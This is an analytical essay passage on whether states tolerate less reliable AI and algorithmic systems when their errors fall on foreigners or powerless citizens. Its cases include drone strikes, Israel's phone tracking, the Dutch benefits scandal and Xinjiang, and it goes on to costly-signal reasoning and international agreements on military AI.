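The clearest case of a citizen getting an advantage did not depend on AI. Anwar al-Awlaki, a Muslim cleric born in New Mexico, joined al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. American officials accused him of helping to plan attacks, including the 2009 attempt to blow up an airliner over Detroit. An American drone strike killed him in September 2011.

In July 2010, before the strike, the Justice Department wrote a long legal opinion on whether the government could kill al-Awlaki. The opinion considered a law against murdering Americans abroad and the constitutional rights he kept as a citizen. It concluded that the strike would be lawful if he posed a continuing and imminent threat and capturing him was not feasible. A Yemeni member of the same group had no such constitutional rights, so the government did not need an opinion like this to kill him.

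In 2013 President Barack Obama's guidance made some of this extra care routine. If officials proposed to kill an American outside active war zones, the Justice Department had to analyse whether the strike was legal and the president had to decide. If the person was a foreigner, the head of the agency carrying out the strike could usually approve it if senior officials from the other agencies agreed.

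Al-Awlaki received a review that foreigners did not. This difference came from the Constitution and from laws that explicitly protect Americans. Political weakness cannot explain it, because few Americans have had less public support than al-Awlaki, and he still received the review. The law of war can't explain it either, because he and his Yemeni colleagues were members of the same armed group in the same conflict.

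The extra review was still weak protection. It took place in secret, nobody represented al-Awlaki, and in 2010 a judge dismissed his father's lawsuit to stop the killing. The judge asked why the government needed a court's approval to wiretap an American abroad but not to kill one. The 2013 guidance applied the same "near certainty" standard to everyone, so an American got more reviewers than a foreigner but not a higher standard of proof.

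The review also protected only people the government knew were American. In 2013 the attorney general told Congress that American strikes had killed four citizens since 2009, and that the government had deliberately targeted only al-Awlaki. One of the others was his 16-year-old son. In January 2015 the strike that killed the Italian aid worker Giovanni Lo Porto also killed Warren Weinstein, an American hostage, because nobody involved knew that either man was there. A state that values its citizens highly can still fail to protect them from this sort of mistake if it doesn't know who is in the building.

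### When Israel tracked its own population

If urgency lowers standards, it should lower them at home too. In March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, to use a secret counterterrorism database of phone locations to trace people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The health ministry then texted them orders to quarantine.

The tracking made many mistakes, partly because phone data could not reliably show whether two people had shared a room or been on opposite sides of a wall. Haaretz reported in July 2020 that the system had mistakenly sent about 12,000 Israelis into quarantine. In October, Israel's state comptroller found that only 3.5% of the contacts the Shin Bet identified turned out to be infected, compared with 24% of those the health ministry's investigators found through interviews.

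The 3.5% doesn't measure the system's precision as a contact tracer, because many people who are exposed to a virus don't catch it. It does mean that the tracking system quarantined about 29 people for each infected person it found, compared with about four for the interviewers. Under the cost formula, quarantining a group in which 3.5% are infected makes sense only if missing an infected person is at least 28 times as bad as isolating someone needlessly. During an epidemic, a government that cared equally about everyone could reasonably believe that.

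Israel accepted a high rate of unnecessary quarantines among its own citizens, using a tool that, like Lavender, came from intelligence work. This is good evidence that urgency matters, but weak evidence that Israel would have accepted an equally poor tool for choosing whom to bomb if the targets had been citizens. A needless quarantine confines someone for two weeks at most.

Israelis also had remedies that people in Gaza did not have. They could appeal against a quarantine order, and many won. In April 2020, about six weeks after the programme began, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not continue it without legislation, which parliament passed in July. In March 2021 the court restricted the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with investigators. The government briefly revived it when the Omicron variant arrived that November, but dropped it within days.

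This roughly fits the urgency explanation, because the standard fell in an emergency and then recovered. But it recovered largely because judges intervened at the request of Israeli organisations. A Palestinian in the West Bank can petition the same court, but would find it very hard to challenge secret phone tracking without knowing it had happened. The Shin Bet has published no error rate for its use of the data in counterterrorism.

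### The Dutch benefits scandal

Two cases from outside war and border control test whether powerless citizens fare better than foreigners. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had made small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature, and the authority ordered them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs, and some parents lost custody of their children.

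From 2013 the authority used an algorithm to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the algorithm raised the score if the applicant was not a Dutch citizen. The officials were not told why an application's score was high.

This looks like a lower standard applied directly to foreigners. Suppose, for illustration, that the authority reviewed every application with a score above 0.8 and that foreign nationality added 0.1. It would review a foreigner whose other details scored 0.71 but not a citizen whose details scored 0.79, so it would be acting against the foreigner on weaker evidence about that person's own conduct.

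A defender of the algorithm could reply that foreigners might make more mistakes on complicated Dutch forms, in which case nationality would help predict errors and the threshold would be the same for everyone. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality was unnecessary and discriminatory. Even if nationality had predicted mistakes well, that would not have justified treating them as fraud.

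However, many of the victims were Dutch citizens, often with low incomes or a migration background. In 2018 the tax authority still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier. The algorithm's nationality input cannot explain how these citizens were treated. Their treatment fits better with political weakness and a law that officials and judges interpreted as requiring full repayment.

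After years of work by journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament, the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered victims at least €30,000 each. That is five times what the American military offered for each death in Kunduz, although the Dutch victims had waited far longer. Foreign residents of the Netherlands were eligible too, so living in a country whose parliament was willing to investigate mattered more than being a citizen of it.

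### Policing the Uyghurs

In Xinjiang, in western China, a police system's errors fell overwhelmingly on Chinese citizens. The system, called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. Most of those it targets are Uyghurs or members of other mainly Muslim minorities.

Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app for its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app directed officers to investigate people for behaviour such as using too much electricity, avoiding the neighbours or often leaving home by the back door. According to a leaked government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019), the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017.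 Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to what the government calls vocational training centres and former inmates describe as prison camps, and arrested another 706.

No one can calculate a meaningful false positive rate from these figures. If the purpose was to find people planning violence, nearly all the flags must have been wrong, since it is not credible that more than 15,000 people in one region were plotting attacks. If the purpose was to detain anyone who seemed religious or disloyal, many flags were correct by the government's own definition, and better software would only have made the repression more efficient. The Chinese government says that the centres were a response to terrorism and that they closed in 2019.

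Xinjiang is the best evidence that a state can accept extremely low standards against its own citizens. Deadly attacks in the years before may have contributed by creating urgency, but mass detention continued long after any emergency could explain it. The law of war was not involved either. The Uyghurs had no free press, independent courts or vote that could have held the government accountable for its mistakes.

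A supporter of the foreignness explanation could argue that Chinese officials regard Uyghurs as outsiders despite their passports. That may well be true, and something similar may apply to Dutch citizens with a second nationality and to Bengali-speaking Indians. But this argument changes the meaning of "foreign" from non-citizen to anyone the government does not regard as fully one of its own. Under that definition, citizenship offers such people little protection, and a person's legal nationality is a poor guide to whether a state will tolerate errors that fall on them.

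### How much does each explanation account for?

Targeting software is less accurate when the enemy hides, but that does not explain why an army acts on the software's output. Suppose an army strikes only when it is at least 90% sure of a target. It might reach that threshold for 800 of 1,000 fighters in uniform, but for only 50 if they dressed as civilians. If it kept the threshold, it would strike far fewer people, about as reliably as before. Hiding leads to more errors per strike only if the army lowers its threshold or overestimates how sure it is. Hiding also cannot explain the errors in the Dutch case, because the parents were not hiding.

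The lack of ground truth explains somewhat more, because an army may not know that a system it believes is 90% accurate is really 70% accurate. It also explains why nobody can say how accurate Lavender was. But when a state could check and doesn't, as with Britain's English-language tests, the missing data is partly a result of the low standard rather than its cause.

The law of war probably explains much of the gap between targeting and policing. It allows an army to kill fighters without a trial, while police may normally use lethal force only against an immediate threat. But governments have some choice about when those looser rules apply. In 2017 the American government loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia. Somalis were just as foreign before that, so nationality cannot explain the change. But the change was a political decision that would have been much harder to make about a place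 full of American voters.

Urgency best explains sudden changes, such as Israel raising its limits on civilian deaths in Gaza after 7 October 2023. Israel's phone tracking in 2020 shows that fear can lower standards at home too. But urgency explains little about systems such as Mobile Fortify or the Dutch algorithm, which the authorities used for months or years and had time to test.

Political weakness explains the widest range of cases, including the two in which many or most of the victims were citizens. It also fits the treatment of foreigners, such as Lo Porto's family, who had influential supporters. The main case it fails to explain is al-Awlaki's, because his citizenship gave him legal protection that he was too unpopular to get otherwise.

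Citizenship itself therefore plays a smaller role. Citizens get more legal review before the state deliberately kills them, more control over their photographs and better access to some courts. No state in these cases published a stricter limit on wrong matches for citizens than for foreigners. Much of the effect of foreignness seems to be indirect. Being foreign usually means having no vote, few ways to sue and, in war, living where the loosest rules apply. A citizen in the same position can be treated in much the same way.

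## Does using AI at home show that a state trusts it?

A government that uses an AI system on its own citizens risks lawsuits, scandals and lost votes if the system fails, so it presumably believes that the system works. This could help foreigners judge an army or border agency's claims about its software. The agency has a reason to exaggerate the software's reliability, but its claims are more believable if the same government also relies on the software at home. However, the Dutch tax authority and the American immigration agencies both exposed citizens to tools they had not shown to be reliable. The more readily a government would adopt a system it knew to be bad, the less its domestic use reveals.

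### The logic of costly signals

Political scientists would call domestic use a costly signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that nobody can rely on what a person says if everyone knows that person has a reason to bluff. A government that is willing to fight can prove it by doing something that a bluffing government would be unwilling to do. The paper credits the political scientist James Fearon (1997) with distinguishing two ways to do this. A government can sink costs by spending money it can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands, for example by publicly promising to defend an ally, which harms the government only if it breaks the promise.

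CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied this theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it fails to follow through. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models.

Using a system on citizens is most like tying hands, because most of the expense comes only if the system fails. A police force pays for its cameras either way, but if they are inaccurate, it also pays for lawsuits and inquiries. Unlike a leader who threatens war, a police force that buys cameras usually isn't trying to convince foreigners of anything, so the purchase is more credible because there was no reason to bluff. This advantage would disappear if governments learned that using their systems at home made them easier to defend abroad.

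Bayes' rule tells us how strong the signal is. In terms of odds,

odds after adoption = odds before × (chance of adopting a reliable system / chance of adopting an unreliable one).

Suppose an outsider thinks a system is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that the government knows which it is. If the government adopts 80% of reliable systems at home and 20% of unreliable ones, the outsider should be 80% confident that an adopted system is reliable. If it still adopts 80% of reliable systems but also 60% of unreliable ones, because their errors do it little harm, the outsider should be only 57% confident.

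| Share of unreliable systems adopted | Confidence if the government adopts the system | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

In every row the government adopts 80% of reliable systems. In the last row it also adopts 80% of unreliable systems, so adoption there is no evidence that a system is reliable.

The government may also be wrong about its own system. If its internal tests are right only three times in four, it will adopt 65% of reliable systems and 35% of unreliable ones, even in the favourable case in the first row. The outsider's confidence then rises to only 65%, instead of 80%. Police in several American cities probably bought Geolitica's crime predictions in good faith, although hardly any of its predictions for Plainfield came true.

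### When is a bad system too expensive to adopt?

A simple model shows what has to be true for the signal to work. Suppose that using a system is worth B to the government each year and that the system makes E errors. A share v of the errors comes to light, and each of those costs the government c in compensation, legal fees and political damage. Ignoring the price of the software, the government gains from using the system if

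B > v × c × E.

Suppose a government gains £1 million a year from using an AI system, whether or not the system is reliable. A reliable system makes 10 errors a year, an unreliable one makes 1,000, and each error that comes to light costs the government £20,000. If every error comes to light, the reliable system's errors cost £200,000 and the unreliable one's cost £20 million, so the government will adopt only the reliable system. If only one error in 50 comes to light, the costs fall to £4,000 and £400,000, and the government gains from adopting either. The result is the same if every error comes to light but costs the government only £400 because the victims cannot sue and few voters care about them. Domestic use is therefore good evidence that a state trusts a system only if errors come to light and the people harmed can make the government pay.

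What adoption reveals also depends on whether the government can withdraw the system. A government that can easily drop a system risks little by trying a bad one, so its decision to start using the system reveals less and its decision to keep using it reveals more. Suppose that after a year the government keeps 90% of reliable systems and 30% of unreliable ones. An outsider who was 57% confident that the system was reliable after the initial adoption should then be 80% confident if it is still in use. If the government had signed a ten-year contract that it couldn't cancel, continued use would provide no evidence of reliability.

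Finally, the domestic task has to resemble the foreign one, because a government can trust a system enough to question people while knowing that it is far too inaccurate for a missile strike. Suppose that wrongly stopping someone in the street for five minutes is a tenth as bad as missing a wanted person. By the earlier formula, the police should act on any flag that is more than about 9% likely to be right, so a government that uses the system for such stops need only believe that about one flag in eleven is correct. If it used the same software to choose people to bomb, and a wrong flag was nine times as bad as a miss, it would need to be 90% sure that a flag was right.

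The populations need to be similar too, because the same software is less precise where real targets are rarer. A government's good reasons for trusting a system in its own cities might not apply in a foreign province where it has never tested the system.

### A strong case and a weak one

London's live facial recognition is a fairly strong case, because a man officers wrongly stopped could sue, and the police publish their false alerts and could switch the cameras off at any time. The police still use the cameras, which is good evidence that they trust the technology to pick out people for a short conversation.

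But the force also began routine use after poor trial results, so treating that decision as proof of accuracy would have badly misled an outsider. The later evidence is better mainly because the force now publishes its results, and anyone who can read them has little need to infer its confidence from its behaviour. The argument has this problem in general, because a state's use of AI at home best indicates its confidence when errors are visible, and outsiders can then count the errors themselves.

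The use of Mobile Fortify at home is poor evidence that the Department of Homeland Security has good reason to trust the app, because the citizens most exposed to its errors have little influence and the department has published no error rate. ICE's assurance to Congress that the app is "definitive" adds little, since the agency faces almost no consequences for being wrong if nobody can check.

### Tools that come home from abroad

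A government may also use a foreign-policy tool at home simply because it already owns the tool. In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that foreign interventions have a "boomerang effect". A government that controls a population abroad faces few legal limits, so it can experiment with new methods, some of which it later uses on its own citizens.

Coyne and Hall describe four ways this happens. Intervention concentrates power in the national government. It trains people in surveillance and force, and these people later take jobs at home, where they change how police forces and other agencies work. It also pays for equipment that the government can reuse.

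One of their examples is Ralph Van Deman, an American officer who helped compile files on the finances, families and political ties of leading Filipinos after the United States occupied the Philippines in 1898. In 1917 he took charge of a new army intelligence division, which worked with a private patriotic league to watch German Americans and opponents of the war. Another example is the SWAT team, a heavily armed police unit. A former marine who had served in a reconnaissance unit in Vietnam proposed the idea to the Los Angeles police in the 1960s. Under a programme Congress passed in 1997, the Pentagon gives surplus equipment to police forces. It transferred more than $500 million worth in 2011.

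A police force's use of an AI system is weaker evidence of trust if the force got the system free. In the example above, suppose that one error in 50 comes to light and that the software costs £800,000 a year. The reliable system then costs £804,000 in total, which is less than the £1 million benefit, and the unreliable one costs £1.2 million. A force that has to buy the software will choose only the reliable system. If the army has already paid, the force gains from using either. The army's spending may be evidence that it expected the system to be useful abroad, but it isn't evidence of whether the police trust it.

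The Shin Bet's tracking of COVID-19 contacts in 2020 fits this account, because Israel already had the counterterrorism database and used it even though it was poorly suited to contact tracing.

Tools may come home because they worked abroad, and their return would be good evidence if soldiers who had used them for years knew their faults better than any laboratory does. But soldiers can learn about a system's wrong flags only if someone identifies them, and Azmat Khan found that Pentagon investigators almost never visited the sites of reported civilian deaths. An army that rarely checks may know how often a system found a target but very little about how often it found the wrong person.

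Coyne and Hall think that only some of the methods a state uses abroad are later used at home. King Leopold of Belgium's regime in the Congo relied on mutilation and murder, which Belgians would have noticed and rejected at home. Coyne and Hall expect discreet methods, such as electronic surveillance, to return more easily. If they are right, the tools most likely to return are also those whose errors are hardest for voters to see, so their domestic use is the weakest evidence that they are reliable.

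### When the errors fall on citizens without influence

The discount weight can apply to citizens too. If a government counts harm to an unpopular minority less, it will act against that minority on weaker evidence, just as it would against foreigners. The police platform in Xinjiang is the extreme case. The citizens it flagged had almost no way to hold the government accountable for a mistake, so its use at home was not evidence that it was accurate.

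How strongly domestic use suggests that a state trusts a tool depends on which citizens bear the errors. Using it on a random sample of taxpayers, including lawyers and members of parliament, is much better evidence of trust than using it only on benefit claimants.

### Did officials exempt themselves from message scanning?

Officials can also avoid the errors by exempting themselves. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would require online services, including messaging apps, to detect child sexual abuse material. Critics, who call the proposal "Chat Control", have accused officials of wanting privacy for themselves that they would deny others. According to Notebookcheck, a draft leaked in April 2024 indicated that interior ministries wanted to exempt professional accounts and confidential information. A critic quoted in TechRadar's *A "political blackmail"* said that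 a 2025 version exempted government and military accounts from "intrusive and unreliable scanning".

The exemption was narrower than this suggests. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a draft from 3 October, would have stopped companies from scanning accounts that the state uses for national security, policing or military purposes. The exemption would have covered a police chief's work account, but not the chief's private account or, it seems, the work account of an education ministry official.

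The same draft required scanning software to extract only the information strictly necessary to find abuse material. The exemption suggests that the drafters were not certain it would, since scanning a general's work account with software that met this requirement would have put no secrets at risk. The software could wrongly flag a confidential image, which a person would then look at, and hackers might exploit a scanner installed on a phone. The draft also excluded networks that the public cannot join, on the related grounds that they carry less risk of abuse and may contain classified information.

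The exemption does not prove that officials thought the scanner too inaccurate for ordinary people. Revealing a military plan does more damage than revealing a holiday photograph, so a government could reasonably accept an error rate for family chats that it would reject for its army's messages. But anyone who makes this defence accepts that the scanner would make mistakes, and the drafters were willing to let everyone else bear them.

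There were also public warnings about reliability. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who opposed the law, wrote in *Full chat control proposal leaked* that the EU's home affairs commissioner had said police could not act on three in four of the chats and photographs disclosed to them. Some of those reports may have been correct but too vague to investigate, so the figure is not a false positive rate. Still, a government that imposes a scanner on the public but exempts its own security services gives much weaker evidence that it trusts the scanner than one that uses it on everyone.

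### When a state does not use a system at home

By the same logic, a state that uses a system only on foreigners seems to distrust it. In the first row of the table, an outsider's confidence falls from 50% to 20% when the government doesn't adopt the system at home. But the law may have barred the government from using it there.

The EU did not adopt general mandatory scanning, partly because of distrust of the technology. According to Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content, Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light*, the Danish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed deleting the obligation. In its note, the presidency mentioned doubts about whether reliable and accurate detection technology was available. By June 2026, neither the governments' nor the Parliament's negotiating position included general scanning orders, according to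 the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The plan also had legal problems that even an error-free scanner would not have solved. Stanford CIS (2023) reported that the Council's own legal service had found the scanning requirement likely to be illegal. According to a leaked memo that TechRadar describes, the service still thought in 2025 that the plan violated fundamental rights, because it gave access to the communications of potentially all users.

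Suppose the law blocks nine in ten systems whether or not they are reliable, and the government then adopts 80% of the remaining reliable systems and 20% of the remaining unreliable ones. Overall, it adopts 8% of reliable systems and 2% of unreliable ones. An outsider's confidence that a system is reliable still rises from 50% to 80% if the government adopts it, but falls only to 48% if it doesn't. Where the law is strict, a state's failure to use a system at home is therefore almost no evidence that it distrusts the system. Israel does not use Lavender to choose which Israelis to bomb, but it could not lawfully do so even if the software were perfect.

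Voluntary scanning continues in the EU, which reveals less about governments than a mandate would. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others choose to scan, so they take much of the blame for wrong flags. In July 2026 lawmakers allowed voluntary scanning until 2028, according to CNA's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). Talks on a permanent law were due to end on 8 December, but six days earlier Reuter reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) that negotiators had not agreed on important points, including whether companies should be allowed to keep scanning people not suspected of anything.

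### Better evidence of confidence

A modest test is far more informative than a government's decision to use a system at home. Suppose that 1% of a reliable system's flags are wrong and 10% of an unreliable system's are. An independent examiner checks whether 100 flags are correct and passes the system if at most three are wrong. A reliable system would pass about 98% of the time and an unreliable one about 0.8% of the time, so a pass would raise an outsider's confidence that the system is reliable from 50% to over 99%. Domestic adoption raised it to 80% at best. The examiner would have to test the system at the threshold the agency uses, on people like those it will be used on, and would need better evidence than the intelligence that went into the software.

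A government could also take on a burden where none exists. CSET lists sustained verification of AI systems as a signal that burdens the sender over time, since it has to keep submitting to checks. A government could also publicly promise to withdraw a system if its error rate passed a stated limit, which would make it harder to keep using the system past that point. The promise would be more convincing if the government let an outside body measure the error rate and ended exemptions for its own officials.

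A state could most directly show that it trusts a system used on foreigners by promising a fixed payment to everyone the system wrongly harms, whatever their nationality. Errors would then cost the state money even if the victims couldn't vote there. At £20,000 per error, 10 errors a year would cost £200,000 and 1,000 would cost £20 million, the same gap that made domestic use informative in the earlier example.

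Armed forces have a fair reason to resist some of this. CSET notes that transparency can conflict with security, and an enemy who knew when a targeting system failed could exploit it. That supports letting examiners with security clearance see the detailed results, and it doesn't prevent a government from paying compensation. But the payments would be a costly signal only if someone outside the armed forces decided which claims were valid.

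## What does the difference mean for international rules on AI?

Rules against accepting a lower standard of AI reliability for foreigners are worth having only if the lower standard is wrong, which is not obvious. Governments exist largely to protect their own people. Hardly anyone objects when a state runs hospitals only for its residents, so it may seem strange to require it to take equal care with everyone its software might misidentify.

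### May a state count foreigners for less?

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question as it applies to soldiers. In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, published a doctrine for fighting terrorists who live among civilians. It gave an army's first priority to protecting the state's own civilians, followed by foreign civilians in territory under the state's effective control, then the state's soldiers, and then foreign civilians in territory it did not control.

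In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) start from what a state owes its soldiers. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, whose life the state may risk only for a compelling reason. They accept defending other citizens as such a reason, but not sparing a terrorist's neighbours in a place the state does not control. They ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who chose to stay. They hold the terrorists who hid among the neighbours mainly responsible for the neighbours' deaths. In their view, an army must still limit the harm, for example by phoning people to warn them, but need not endanger its troops to do so. Walzer (2016) summed up their position as requiring zero additional risk from soldiers.

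Michael Walzer, an American philosopher of war, had first attacked the doctrine with the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit after Israel's 2008–09 war in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer (2009), in *Israel*, imagined that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the border, and was sheltering behind the people there. They might be Israelis, foreign volunteers, foreign protesters against Israeli policy, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah had brought in. Margalit and Walzer argued that, in retaking the kibbutz, Israel may accept no more harm to the other groups than it would accept to its own citizens. In the threshold formula, this means the discount weight w is 1.

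Kasher and Yadlin objected in The New York Review of Books that Israel controls Manara, so their doctrine already protects everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer replied that Hezbollah would control it, since an army has no need to attack a place it already controls. They also thought phone calls were not enough. Some people stay behind because they are old or sick or have nowhere to go, and finding out whether anyone is left usually requires sending soldiers.

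The part of the exchange that matters most for AI came two months later. Avineri, a political scientist, called it preposterous to expect a state to take as much care of enemy civilians as of its own. Margalit and Walzer agreed that a state need not do so. A state owes its citizens health care, schools and protection against any attacker, and it owes foreigners none of this. But when the state itself imposes a risk on innocent people, it must take the same steps to reduce that risk whatever their nationality.

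In *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, the law professor Robert Sloane doubts that the line is so clear. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks that a father may save his daughter rather than several strangers, and that people may also favor fellow citizens, though less strongly. Killing strangers is worse than failing to save them, so Hurka allows less partiality in killing, but still some. The philosopher McMahan limits the doctrine further, arguing that soldiers fighting for unjust aims can hardly be entitled to kill extra civilians for their own safety.

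Hurka's view would permit some discount, but not one of any size. Modest partiality towards fellow citizens does not seem enough to justify a weight of 0.1, at which the state in the earlier worked example would act on some flags that were more likely wrong than right.

Even Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine supports lower AI reliability for foreigners only in limited cases. It gives foreigners under a state's effective control priority over the state's own soldiers, and a state controls its airports, asylum offices and streets. Someone who accepts the whole doctrine should therefore reject a looser face-match threshold for foreigners at passport control, especially since no soldier is at risk there.

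In war, the doctrine applies best when checking a target is dangerous. In January 2009 Israeli tank shells killed three daughters and a niece of Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, a doctor in Gaza. According to a letter by the historian Zeev Sternhell, printed alongside Avineri's, the defence ministry said that troops had seen figures in the house whom they suspected of guiding snipers. Getting close enough to find out who they were could have cost a soldier's life. Checking whether the file on the school in Minab was out of date would have cost an analyst a few minutes. (Delay can also cost lives, if the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but that is a reason to count a miss as more costly, whatever the nationality of the people nearby.)

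The distinction between helping and harming is harder to apply to immigration. A state that refuses someone a visa is arguably withholding a benefit that it may give to whomever it likes. But Britain harmed thousands of students when it accused them of fraud on the basis of voice recognition and cancelled visas they already held. Their nationality did not excuse its failure to check the accusations. States have also agreed to ignore nationality in one kind of help, rescue at sea, where a 1979 convention obliges them to assist anyone in distress "regardless of the nationality or status of such a person".

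### What the law requires abroad

The law of war protects people because they are civilians. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 extends its general protections to the whole population of the countries at war and forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality. An additional protocol of 1977 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt. It also prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the military advantage. No rule sets how much harm is excessive, so a commander who gives less weight to foreign lives can approve more strikes without openly breaking the law.

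Sloane argues that states have never given foreign civilians equal weight in practice. In 1999 NATO fought over Kosovo from the air because its governments believed that voters would not tolerate the casualties of a ground war. Sloane finds it nearly impossible to imagine NATO waging the same campaign if the civilians below had been American or western European. A report for the international tribunal on Yugoslavia nevertheless found no clear violation of the rule against excessive harm.

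Campaigners think existing law demands more of AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker who cannot predict how a system will behave cannot take the precautions the law requires, even if the attack hurts nobody. It also argues that an army that chooses a faster method of targeting cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for not checking. This reading is sensible, because otherwise an army could weaken its duties by buying faster software. But it is an advocacy group's interpretation, and the United States and other military powers may not accept it.

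Courts have gone further in protecting foreigners from surveillance than from bombing. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint by foreign journalists and others against the BND, the foreign intelligence service, which intercepts communications between foreigners abroad. The court rejected the government's argument that the constitution did not protect these people, and held that fundamental rights bind German authorities even when they act against foreigners outside Germany. The BND could continue to collect foreigners' messages in bulk, but only for defined purposes, with safeguards for journalists and lawyers, and under independent oversight. In effect, the court raised w above zero but did not require identical treatment, which would have set w at 1.

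A second ruling by the same court, in July 2025, roughly follows Margalit and Walzer's distinction. Yemenis had asked Germany to stop the United States from using its air base at Ramstein for drone strikes, so the harm came from an ally rather than from Germany. The court held that Germany could have a duty to protect people abroad from such harm, but only if it was sufficiently connected to German authority and there was a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The court found no such danger and ruled against the Yemenis.

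The European Court of Human Rights held in 2021 that people caught in the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008 were outside Russia's jurisdiction, so they could not invoke the right to life against it. In 2025 the court took a broader view of jurisdiction in a case about Russia's attacks on Ukraine. The court has no authority over the United States or Israel, so neither ruling helps anyone whom Maven or Lavender wrongly flags.

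### Why states don't agree to stricter limits

States might still agree to be stricter out of self-interest, since their own people are foreigners to every other state. Suppose two states can each choose between a strict AI system and a loose one. Using the loose system brings a state a benefit of 10 and does harm of 15 to the other state's people.

| | B uses the strict system | B uses the loose system |
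|---|---|---|
| A uses the strict system | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −15, B: +10 |
| A uses the loose system | A: +10, B: −15 | A: −5, B: −5 |

The table leaves out how much each state cares about the other's people. If each gives foreigners a weight of 0.2, it counts the harm of 15 it does to them as 3, so in its own reckoning it gains 7 by using the loose system, whatever the other state does. Both therefore use it, and each ends up 5 worse off than if both had used the strict system. A state would choose the strict system on its own only if it gave foreigners a weight above 10/15, or about 0.67.

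An agreement would make both states better off, but only because each can hurt the other. Let r be the share of the 15 in harm that the other state can inflict. If both use loose systems, the outcome is worth 7 − 15r to a state by its own reckoning, so it prefers an agreement only if r is above about 0.47. When the United States bombs Somalia, r is close to zero for the United States, and Somalia has nothing comparable to give up.

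Even equal states would need a way to detect cheating. Suppose one discovered breach would end all trust between the two states for good, and their relationship has a 90% chance of continuing each year. Cheating gains a state 7 a year until the other finds out, after which it loses 8 a year (the gain of 7 minus the full 15). Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 10% a year. Deterring it therefore requires only a modest chance of discovery, but this assumes that the other state can tell a loose system from bad luck. Discovery hardly matters to a state with a low r, because it is content with a world of loose systems.

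This fits the division in the weapons talks in Geneva fairly well. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed it. The first group has relatively little to gain from less reliable targeting software. Russia fits the pattern poorly, because Ukrainian drones regularly hit targets in Russia. It may expect to gain more from such weapons than it loses, or doubt that anyone would comply with the agreement.

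A powerful country has more to gain from common limits as more states and groups acquire weapons that can reach it. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that autonomous weapons may spread to armed groups and criminals.

### What existing agreements say about reliability

None of the main international texts on AI sets a maximum error rate.

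| Text | On reliability | Legal force | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | "appropriate and rigorous testing" | None | No outside check |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Measures "to promote the reliability" of systems | Binding on states that ratify it | National defence |
| Geneva draft on autonomous weapons (December 2025) | States "should" test, including in realistic simulations | Undecided | Software that only recommends targets |

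The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it would apply to Maven. Its commitments apply whether or not the people harmed are the endorsing state's own citizens, but each government decides what testing is appropriate.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts, but support for them has fallen. About 60 governments endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" at Seoul in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 governments at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its outcome. Neither the United States nor China did. Human Rights Watch criticises the declaration and the summits for talking abstractly about "responsibility", which may obscure states' existing obligations under international law. The UN General Assembly has also taken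 up military AI and convened informal exchanges on it in Geneva in June 2026.

The Council of Europe convention does more for migrants. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024, and it takes effect once five signatories, including three of the Council's members, have ratified it. It covers public authorities, including immigration offices and the police, and states must apply it without discrimination. They need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover defence at all. The convention could therefore help a foreigner whom software misidentifies in an asylum interview, but not one misidentified before an air strike.

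### The Geneva weapons talks

The Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons come closest to regulating AI reliability in war. The convention restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and its member states make decisions by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a future instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. More than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

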